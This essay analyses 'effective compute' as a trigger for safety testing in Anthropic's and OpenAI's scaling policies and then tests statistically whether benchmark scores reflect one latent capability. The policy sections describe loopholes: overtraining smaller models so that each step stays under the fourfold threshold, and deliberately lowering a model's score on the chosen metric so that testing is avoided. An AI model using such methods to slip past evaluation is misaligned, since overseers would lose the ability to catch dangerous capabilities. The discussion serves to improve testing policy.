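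The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy also used effective compute to restrict training without any testing. If a model required stronger security that was not yet in place, Anthropic would not train any other model with equal or greater effective compute. A small measurement error could therefore determine whether a training run continued.

The same document also used a broader version of the unit that included post-training. To define a dramatic acceleration of AI research, Anthropic estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. It got this figure by multiplying 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for post-training. The 2.8 comes from Ho and colleagues' loss-based study, and the 3 was an informal estimate. At 35-fold a year, effective compute grows fourfold in less than five months. Without post-training, which the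 testing trigger left out, fourfold growth takes nearly seven months, so at that pace the six-month rule would usually have required testing first.

The fourfold trigger no longer applies. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), it appears only in the list of past changes. The complete rewrite of February 2026 (version 3.0) most likely removed it, since the list shows no change to the trigger in the two revisions of 2025 and no removal after the rewrite. Anthropic now promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It gives no number or other measure for this judgement.

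Anthropic still uses effective compute in one footnote. It treats a doubling of the rate of AI progress as a possible sign that AI systems are automating AI research. As an example, it multiplies a threefold increase in compute by a threefold gain in efficiency to get a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold scaleup in the same time. Anthropic does not specify in this example whether the efficiency gain is loss-matched or task-matched. It admits that the doubling threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

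### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. In it, OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". In a summary quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI made a more definite promise to test at every doubling of effective compute during training runs.

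OpenAI never defined effective compute, so it is unclear how the company meant to measure it. Listing a major breakthrough as a separate condition adds to the uncertainty. Effective compute normally includes better algorithms, so a major breakthrough should have met the first condition. OpenAI may have meant something closer to plain training compute, or may have wanted a second trigger for gains that its measure would miss.

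In the same document, OpenAI noted that capabilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate, which is a good argument against relying on any single measure. It therefore assessed cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy separately, and a rise in any one was enough to trigger its safety commitments. OpenAI did not apply this reasoning to the doubling rule.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not use effective compute to decide which models to test. OpenAI now tests any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. This covers every frontier model it plans to release, as well as smaller updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. An internal advisory group decides unclear cases.

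OpenAI also observed that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before. It gave this as a reason for more frequent releases, but the observation is also a reason to distrust a trigger based on pretraining. OpenAI was still using the framework's capability thresholds in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might meet the highest cybersecurity threshold.

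### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-known dispute over the fourfold trigger concerns Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024 under the first version of its policy. Anthropic's internal test of agentic coding requires a model to fix a bug in an open-source codebase, or add a feature to it, from a written description. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic nevertheless said that the new model did not reach the fourfold threshold for its full evaluation protocol.

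Both statements can be true. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold increase in compute is 0.6 of a tenfold increase. A gain of 26 points would therefore correspond to less than a fourfold increase only if scores on the coding test rose by more than 43 points with each tenfold increase. Epoch AI found much shallower slopes of 12 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on MATH Level 5. At 17 points per tenfold increase, the gain would correspond to about 34 times the compute. But a coding test could have a much steeper curve, and nobody has published the curve for this one.

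The result is easier to explain if Anthropic used loss, as in its policy's example, because much of the coding gain could have come from post-training, which loss mostly misses. Some critics concluded that a factor of 4 was too large if a model could improve this much on a relevant test without reaching that threshold. One suggested that Anthropic commit to revisiting the threshold if a model scored at least 10% higher on any dangerous-capability test than predicted from Anthropic's main metric.

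Another critic pointed to a possible loophole involving models trained on more data than is optimal for their size. The example has three models, with the smallest trained for longest relative to its size:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N | 20N | 120N² | baseline |
| Second | N/3 | 180N | 360N² | about the same |
| Third | 3N | 60N | 1,080N² | much better |

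Each model uses three times the compute of the one before, so neither step reaches a factor of 4. But the whole improvement comes in the second step, and it is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute.

The loophole exists only under some ways of calculating effective compute. If the developer matches models by performance, the first two models have the same effective compute, and the third has nine times as much and needs testing. If the developer multiplies actual training compute by a fixed factor for better architecture, each step counts as threefold. The third model would then need testing if the developer last tested the first model, but not if it tested the second, perhaps because of a calendar rule.

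The critic thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably trained further past the optimum than Claude 3 Opus, because its price was lower. If so, it resembles the second model in the example, and multiplying its training compute by a fixed factor would overstate its effective compute. The loophole would therefore not explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below the threshold, though it would matter for the next model.

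The public statement leaves out the measured ratio, the reference recipe and the metric. The ratio could have been 1.5 or 3.9. It is also unknown whether Anthropic had predicted the coding score. The practical effect may have been small, because Claude 3 Opus had come out in March 2024 and the three-month rule would have required new tests at about the same time.

### The case against the trigger

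In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Thomas Larsen argued that effective compute is too ambiguous to use as a trigger in safety policies. A definition needs a benchmark, a scale and a set of baseline techniques, and neither company had given all three. Anthropic's first policy named a possible metric but did not explain how to count post-training that improves task performance without lowering loss. According to a reply to the post, Google DeepMind's policy also referred to effective compute.

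Larsen also described how the trigger could err in the other direction, by overstating a gain. If the reference recipe is a 2016 LSTM whose loss curve flattens at large scale, switching to a transformer could count as a millionfold increase in effective compute even if the real difference in capability is small. For a testing trigger, this error is less serious because it only causes an unnecessary test, while an error that hides a large gain can let a dangerous model go untested.

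Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds*, which Larsen cites on these limitations, contains the objection that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the chosen performance metric does. Loss on general web text tracks risk poorly. Very little of that text concerns weapons or hacking, so a model could improve greatly at either with almost no change in its average loss.

One reader asked Larsen why developers don't use actual training compute, which is easier to establish. Larsen replied that a large algorithmic improvement can produce a much more capable model with the same compute. M, for example, would never trigger a test based on actual compute. With either measure, a dangerous ability that is absent in one model could appear within the next fourfold increase, before any test is due.

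### Triggering on benchmark scores directly

Larsen proposed replacing effective compute with a simple benchmark such as MMLU or GPQA. A developer would run the benchmark regularly and carry out the full safety tests after, for example, every 5% improvement. The rule would be clear to everyone, and it would still work if developers moved to very different kinds of model. Running the benchmark would add little cost.

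However, the same gain in points can take very different amounts of compute. On the example test with a ceiling of 95%, going from 55% to 60% takes 1.4 times the compute, but going from 89% to 94% takes nearly nine times. A model at 91% can never gain another five points, so the rule would stop working until the developer chose a harder test. With 198 questions, the difference between two models' scores also has a standard error of up to about five points, so chance would often trigger the rule or prevent it from triggering. Using several benchmarks of different difficulty would reduce both problems.

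Developers can also game benchmarks more easily than a count of operations. Larsen accepts this but replies that effective compute has the same weakness, because it also depends on a benchmark. A developer could make a model do badly on the chosen measure and claim that effective compute had not increased. This applies to loss too, because changing the data mixture can raise the loss on one kind of text while improving results elsewhere.

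The strongest argument for using loss is that a developer can measure it at any point in training, whereas a half-trained model may score at chance on a hard benchmark and do better only after fine-tuning. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty in 2023 and promised to fine-tune models partway through training to test them. Early warning matters most for very large runs, where a model could reach a dangerous level of capability long before training ends.

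Anthropic's 2024 plan to track coding and science datasets during pretraining could have measured abilities relevant to the risks early. If Anthropic used loss on those datasets, it would have had a smooth signal from the start of training. But loss on correct answers does not always track task success, as the earlier HumanEval comparison showed. A weighted average of the datasets could also hide a large gain in one area, as it hides M's reasoning gain when the knowledge test has most of the weight.

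A developer could use both loss and benchmarks by tracking loss during training, running a few benchmarks at intervals, and starting the full tests as soon as any one measure passes its limit. This would extend OpenAI's 2023 reasoning about separate risk categories to the trigger itself. M would then need testing because of its reasoning score, whatever its loss. This approach would cause more false alarms, and Anthropic's experience with testing every three months suggests that these could make the work less thorough.

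## Do the tasks agree? Testing for a single underlying quantity

If one underlying quantity determined all of a model's scores, the compute figures implied by its scores on separate tasks would agree to within measurement error, and effective compute would mean the same thing on every task. Comparing the figures is therefore a way to test whether such a quantity exists.

### Deriving the test

Suppose that every model m has a latent quantity θ_m, an unobserved number that explains its scores on all tasks. Its expected score on task j is then

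S_j = g_j(θ_m)

where g_j is the same for every model and always rises with θ. Suppose also that the reference recipe's latent quantity, θ_ref(C), always rises with training compute C. The earlier argument about shared link functions then applies with θ in place of loss, and M's implied compute on task j is

C_j = θ_ref⁻¹(θ_M)

The task's own curve, g_j, cancels out, so every task must give the same implied compute, apart from error.

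This is a weaker hypothesis than a shared dependence on loss, because θ can be any quantity. For example, post-training might raise θ without lowering loss. M's tasks would then give figures that agree with each other but not with its loss-matched figure.

The derivation also assumes that the reference recipe can reach M's score on every task and that all models are tested under the same conditions. A statistical test needs a standard error for each figure. The errors should be independent between tasks and roughly symmetrical on a log scale, which rules out tasks where M scores near the floor or ceiling.

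Let x_j be the base-10 logarithm of the implied compute on task j, s_j its standard error, and x̂ the average weighted by 1/s_j². The heterogeneity statistic is

Q = Σ ((x_j − x̂) / s_j)²

If one figure fits all n tasks, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and averages n − 1.

### Five figures for model M

Suppose M takes four new tests as well as the 198-question test used earlier, with these results:

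| Test | x_j | Standard error | Implied compute (FLOP) | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.90 | 0.15 | 7.9 × 10²² | 8.3 |
| Reading | 22.30 | 0.10 | 2.0 × 10²² | 2.8 |
| Commonsense | 22.40 | 0.12 | 2.5 × 10²² | 0.3 |
| Programming | 23.00 | 0.20 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 7.1 |
| The 198-question test | 22.36 | 0.10 | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.2 |

The weighted average is 22.47, or 2.9 × 10²² FLOP, and Q is 19.7. With 4 degrees of freedom, Q would exceed 9.5 by chance only 5% of the time, and 19.7 about once in 1,700 times. A single figure therefore does not fit M, and the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of five.

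Q measures how sure we can be that the figures differ, but not how far apart they are. With enough questions, even a trivial difference would become significant. A standard estimate of the real variance between tasks, τ², removes the part of Q that error explains:

τ² = (Q − (n − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw), where w = 1/s_j²

For M, τ is 0.25, so a typical task's figure differs from the centre by a factor of about 1.8, even before measurement error.

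Nearly all the disagreement is between two groups of tests. Reading, commonsense and the 198-question test give estimates of about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, while mathematics and programming give about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. But we chose these groups after seeing the results, which makes the split look more convincing than it is. A new mathematics test would be a fairer check of the split.

### What a disagreement can mean

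Separate abilities are only one explanation for a high Q. The table lists the main possibilities and how to tell them apart.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Several abilities | Tests of the same ability agree, and tests of different abilities do not | Add more tests of each ability |
| Unusual reference recipe | Most models deviate on the same tasks in the same direction | Repeat with another reference recipe |
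| Contamination | One benchmark gives a much higher figure than similar benchmarks | Write new questions of the same kind |
| Wrong reference curve | Even new models trained with the reference recipe disagree across tasks | Train more reference models |

A fairly small error in the curves could explain M's result. Suppose the standard errors above cover only the choice of questions, and each reference curve is independently off by about 0.2, a factor of 1.6. Including that error lowers Q to 6.9, below the 5% limit.

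The reference recipe may also be unusual. In Krajewski and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on C4's web pages scored no better than chance on code. With C4 as the reference data, almost any modern model would have a much higher effective-compute figure for programming than for reading.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used agreement between two mathematics benchmarks to look for contamination. If scores on both are S-shaped functions of the same compute, their logits, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score p, should lie on a straight line. The team checked whether models released after the AIME 2025 competition scored higher on it than their scores on the older MATH-500 benchmark would predict. Across 90 models they scored slightly higher, but chance could explain the difference (p-value 0.15).

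M's pattern could also come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which would help most with mathematics and programming. Even if M's pretraining was ordinary, that would still count as a case of several abilities, because the scores can move separately.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose that knowledge and reasoning are completely separate abilities, but that both improve as the reference recipe gets more compute. Each training budget then produces a particular combination of the two, and these combinations form a path as the budget grows. Any model on that path passes the test, including every model trained with the reference recipe and any model from another recipe that happens to develop both abilities in the same proportions.

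A pass therefore shows that M has the same mix of abilities as some reference model, which is enough to give it one effective-compute figure on these tasks. It does not rule out that the next model will have a mix that matches no reference model.

Tests can also appear to agree because they are imprecise. If each of M's five tests had a quarter as many questions, and question sampling were the only source of error, the standard errors would double and Q would fall to 4.9. The same fivefold gap between the extremes would then pass as agreement.

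### One large component in benchmark scores

Most of the evidence comes from tables of benchmark scores rather than from implied compute. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, called the first component. It then finds the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If every score depended linearly on one quantity, the first component would explain all the variation except noise.

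Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first component was close to an overall average, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming.

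Later studies with other models and tests also found one large component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. But those five did not include MMLU-Pro, whose scores correlated at only 0.04 with HumanEval scores.

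These percentages depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Suppose five tests measure unrelated skills, but training compute accounts for 90% of the variance in each score. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.9, and the first component explains 92% of the total variance. Among models with equal compute, the scores would be uncorrelated, and the first component would explain only about 20%.

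Even though one component explains 92% of the variance in this example, the remaining variance can be large in units of compute. If the standard deviation of the models' training compute is one order of magnitude, the compute figures implied by two tests of the same model would typically differ by a factor of about three.

Time has a similar effect to compute. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks covering long periods correlate more strongly because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

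Component analysis can also make scores look less unified than they are. If two benchmarks have S-shaped curves with different midpoints, one score rises while the other is flat, which can create a second component even when a single quantity determines both scores.

### A second component, and others

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component explained only about half the variance. The analysis left out benchmarks created before 2023 and models with fewer than eight scores, so the models probably differed less in overall ability than those in Ruan and colleagues' sample.

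A second component was borderline significant when compared with random data. It had positive weights on benchmarks of computer use and office work, and negative weights on tests of video, images and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

The missing scores make the result less certain. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This probably hides some differences between models, because a model with an unusual strength may get a typical score on a test it never took.

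*AGC-Bench* (2026) looked for a separate creativity factor by testing 83 models in six creative domains, and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. The factor remained after the team removed the part of each score that they could predict from performance on letter-string analogies, a reasoning puzzle. This is some evidence that creative ability is more than reasoning ability. But one puzzle is an imperfect measure of general capability, so the adjusted scores probably still reflected some of it.

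### Compute equivalents with more than one capability

Ruan and colleagues also converted their components into effective compute, which they called "f-equivalent FLOPs", where f is the reference family. They used Meta's Llama-2 as the reference. Within each model family, the first component rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9.

In slightly simplified notation, let S_m be the list of a model's capabilities. Suppose the reference family's capabilities are ν + λ × log C, where ν is a starting point and λ the gain in each capability per unit of log compute. If task j gives the capabilities the weights β_j, then

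log C_j = β_j · (S_m − ν) / (β_j · λ)

If there is only one capability, β_j cancels and every task gives the same figure. If there are several, β_j cancels only if S_m lies on the reference family's line, so comparing the figures from different tasks tests whether it does.

Suppose there are two capabilities, general and reasoning, and both equal 0 for the reference recipe at 10²² FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.0 to general capability and 0.5 to reasoning. A new model trained with 10²² FLOP has a general capability of 0.4 and a reasoning capability of 0.6. Its compute multiplier is 2.5 on a task that uses only general capability, 16 on a task that uses only reasoning, and 4.6 on a task that weights them equally.

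Ruan and colleagues predicted with three components because this worked best in most of their experiments. They fitted the method to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B, then predicted the results of 30 larger ones. On tasks such as unscrambling words, three-digit subtraction and answering questions in Persian, their predictions were much better with the components than with raw training compute.

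The weights also changed with the prompt. MMLU and HumanEval counted for more when the models reasoned step by step on GSM8K than when they did not. A model's Llama-2 equivalent can therefore depend on how a benchmark is run.

### Skills that respond differently to size and data

Ruan and colleagues treated training compute as one number. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, separated it into the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. They modelled skill k in model family i as

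skill_ik = a_ik + b_k log N + c_k log D + d_k log N × log D

The family term a_ik differs for each skill, so a family can be efficient at producing knowledge but inefficient at producing reasoning. The other constants are the same for all families. Each benchmark score is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the skills.

The team used 12 benchmarks and 30 model families. For each family in turn, they used data from the other families and that family's smallest model to predict the scores of its larger models. Predictions based on a few shared skills were about as accurate as predictions that treated each benchmark separately, or more accurate. Three skills, which the team called reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, gave the best predictions on the combined benchmarks.

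Reasoning skill depended mainly on the number of parameters, while knowledge depended strongly on both parameters and training tokens. Instruction tuning greatly improved instruction following in every model family examined but had mixed effects on reasoning. So if two models from one family used the same training compute, but one is larger and the other was trained on more tokens, the compute implied by their scores can differ by task.

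The names of the skills are less well supported than the predictions. "Knowledge" mainly reflects ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which other researchers often classify as commonsense reasoning. Instruction following merges with the other skills when there are two skills instead of three, and the team's interpretation of that skill no longer holds when there are four.

### Different best sizes for knowledge and code

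Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* because they trained the models themselves and held compute fixed. At each compute budget, they varied model size and gave smaller models more data.

If a single quantity θ determined every score, all tasks would have the same best model size at a given compute budget, because the model with the highest θ would score highest on every task, however steep the task's curve. Comparing models at a fixed budget also avoids the main weakness of the agreement test, since no model can do better on every task simply by using more compute.

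Roberts and colleagues used nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured answer loss on 19 datasets, forming their hypotheses on some and checking them on the rest. At a given budget, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on less data than the best model for code.

The difference might have come from the training data, which was about 58% factual documents and 20% code. To check this, the team varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to more than 80%, all at the smallest budget. A larger share of either kind of text raised the best model size for tasks that used it. But when the relevant text made up the same share of the data, the best model size was still larger for factual tasks than for code tasks. The team suggests facts are harder to compress.

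At 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the choice of held-out text changed the estimated best size by more than 30% with the standard data, and by almost 50% with some other mixtures. At the three largest budgets, the difference still exceeded 10%. The extra compute needed at the wrong size may be a much smaller percentage, because loss changes little near the best size. The experiment is good evidence that facts and code do not depend on one quantity, but it does not show that their compute multipliers differ much.

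*Sloth* seems to show the opposite, since the reasoning skill it estimated depended mostly on model size. However, the two studies define their skills differently, and *Sloth* relies on released models. Their developers often train all sizes in a family on the same number of tokens, which makes the effect of data hard to estimate. Roberts and colleagues' result is more reliable on this point, although their only measure of reasoning was code.

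### Rankings after equal preparation

Some of the disagreement between tasks comes from how much models have been trained on each one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that giving all models the same fine-tuning removed most of newer models' advantage on two benchmarks. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the idea to 24 benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each of 61 models separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

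The team compared the benchmarks' rankings of models with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after, meaning that the share of model pairs two benchmarks put in the same order rose from about 76% to about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

After fine-tuning, the first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and the second's fell from 13% to 7%. Among Qwen models alone, the first component's share rose from 74% to 93%. The wide range of model sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, helps explain why the first component is large, but not why it grew, because the same models were tested before and after fine-tuning.

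Pretraining loss also agreed better with task performance after fine-tuning. The team measured perplexity on text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in pretraining. The average τ between perplexity and benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74. Even perplexity before fine-tuning predicted benchmark rankings after it for base models, with a τ of 0.78, compared with only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models.

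Fine-tuning needs training questions, which many benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) instead uses a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need them, and reports that this also made model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA agree more closely.

These results support a single dominant quantity for small and medium-sized models with equal preparation. But similar rankings are a looser standard than equal implied compute, because a ranking can only place a model between two reference models. For example, the Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained on the same amount of text, so their compute differs by a factor of 2.5. Two benchmarks could both place a model between these two while implying noticeably different compute.

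The benchmarks were also mostly multiple-choice tests, and none measured long computer tasks. Fine-tuning shows what a model could do after further training on a task, but a user or safety tester may need to know what it can do without that training.

### Score limits that move at different speeds

If better recipes raised a single quantity, the compute needed for a given score would fall by the same factor on every task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tracked how the best scores at each level of pretraining compute changed over time, using about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each level, they used the score that only 2% of models exceed.

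The limits were fitted to models from one period and tested on models from the next, in three comparisons running from mid-2024 to March 2025. They were fairly stable for GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR (a test of reasoning about stories). They changed for the hardest level of MATH and, to a lesser extent, for the instruction test IFEval.

The four tasks described as "stable" may still have seen some progress. The share of newer models above the old limit could be anywhere from 0% to 4% on these tasks, compared with the expected 2%. Most of the periods were also only three months long, so a slow change would have been hard to see.

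The team also estimated that, over the whole dataset, the limit for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These estimates hold model size fixed, but not compute, so longer training may explain part of both gains.

After we convert both gains to logits and divide by each benchmark's recent sensitivity to model size, the shift on MATH is still about twice as large on a logarithmic scale. The stronger response of MATH scores to improvement therefore explains only part of the difference. Later models raised the MATH limit mainly at high compute, so no single multiplier describes the change even for this one task.

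In the team's component analysis, the first three components explained about 95% of the variance, but only the first clearly rose with pretraining compute. Ruan and colleagues had found that the smaller components also generally followed compute within a model family. Both results can be true if more compute moves the smaller components in different directions in different families.

### What to expect from a new architecture

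Several of these results contradict the idea that a single quantity determines all scores, apart from noise specific to each task. The best sizes for facts and code differ, mixture-of-experts models gain more on facts than their loss predicts, and looped models gain more on reasoning. The results after common fine-tuning come closest to fitting the idea. If it were true, a new architecture would have one compute multiplier, which a developer could measure on whichever benchmark is cheapest, and any differences between tasks would shrink as the developer added questions.

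If performance instead depends on a dominant quantity plus a few skills, a new architecture would have one multiplier per skill, and tests of the same skill would give similar multipliers. M would have about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP of effective compute on reading and similar tasks, and 8.6 × 10²² on mathematics and programming. A second programming test should then give a figure close to 8.6 × 10²².

Alternatively, an index of many benchmarks may be only a useful average. In that case, M's five figures centre on about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, allowing for real differences between tasks. With so few tests, a standard 95% prediction interval for a sixth task runs from about 5 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer would have to test a new architecture on every task of interest, and the architecture's multiplier could depend on which benchmarks are in the index.

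Epoch AI describes a similar pair of explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one ability drives performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, developers improve many separate abilities at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

Epoch AI considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers included in training, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks that leading models do badly on may also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

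A dominant quantity plus a few skills fits the evidence best, but researchers have not agreed on which skills. Ruan and colleagues found general, reasoning and programming components, while *Sloth* has reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study that found comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The way BETR's choice of web pages affected PIQA suggests that a skill can also be very narrow.

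Component analysis is also a poor guide to new architectures, because it can only detect skills on which the models in the sample differ. In a sample of ordinary transformers, the ability to copy a long passage exactly might never appear as a component, but adding recurrent models with a small fixed memory could reveal it.

In a better experiment, researchers would sort the tests by skill in advance and train the new and reference architectures on the same data at several compute budgets. They could calculate multipliers from half the tests of each skill and use them to predict results on the other half. If one overall multiplier predicts as well as a separate one for each skill, a single figure is enough for that architecture. If the separate multipliers predict better, the skill categories are useful. If neither predicts well, the average describes only the tests that went into it.
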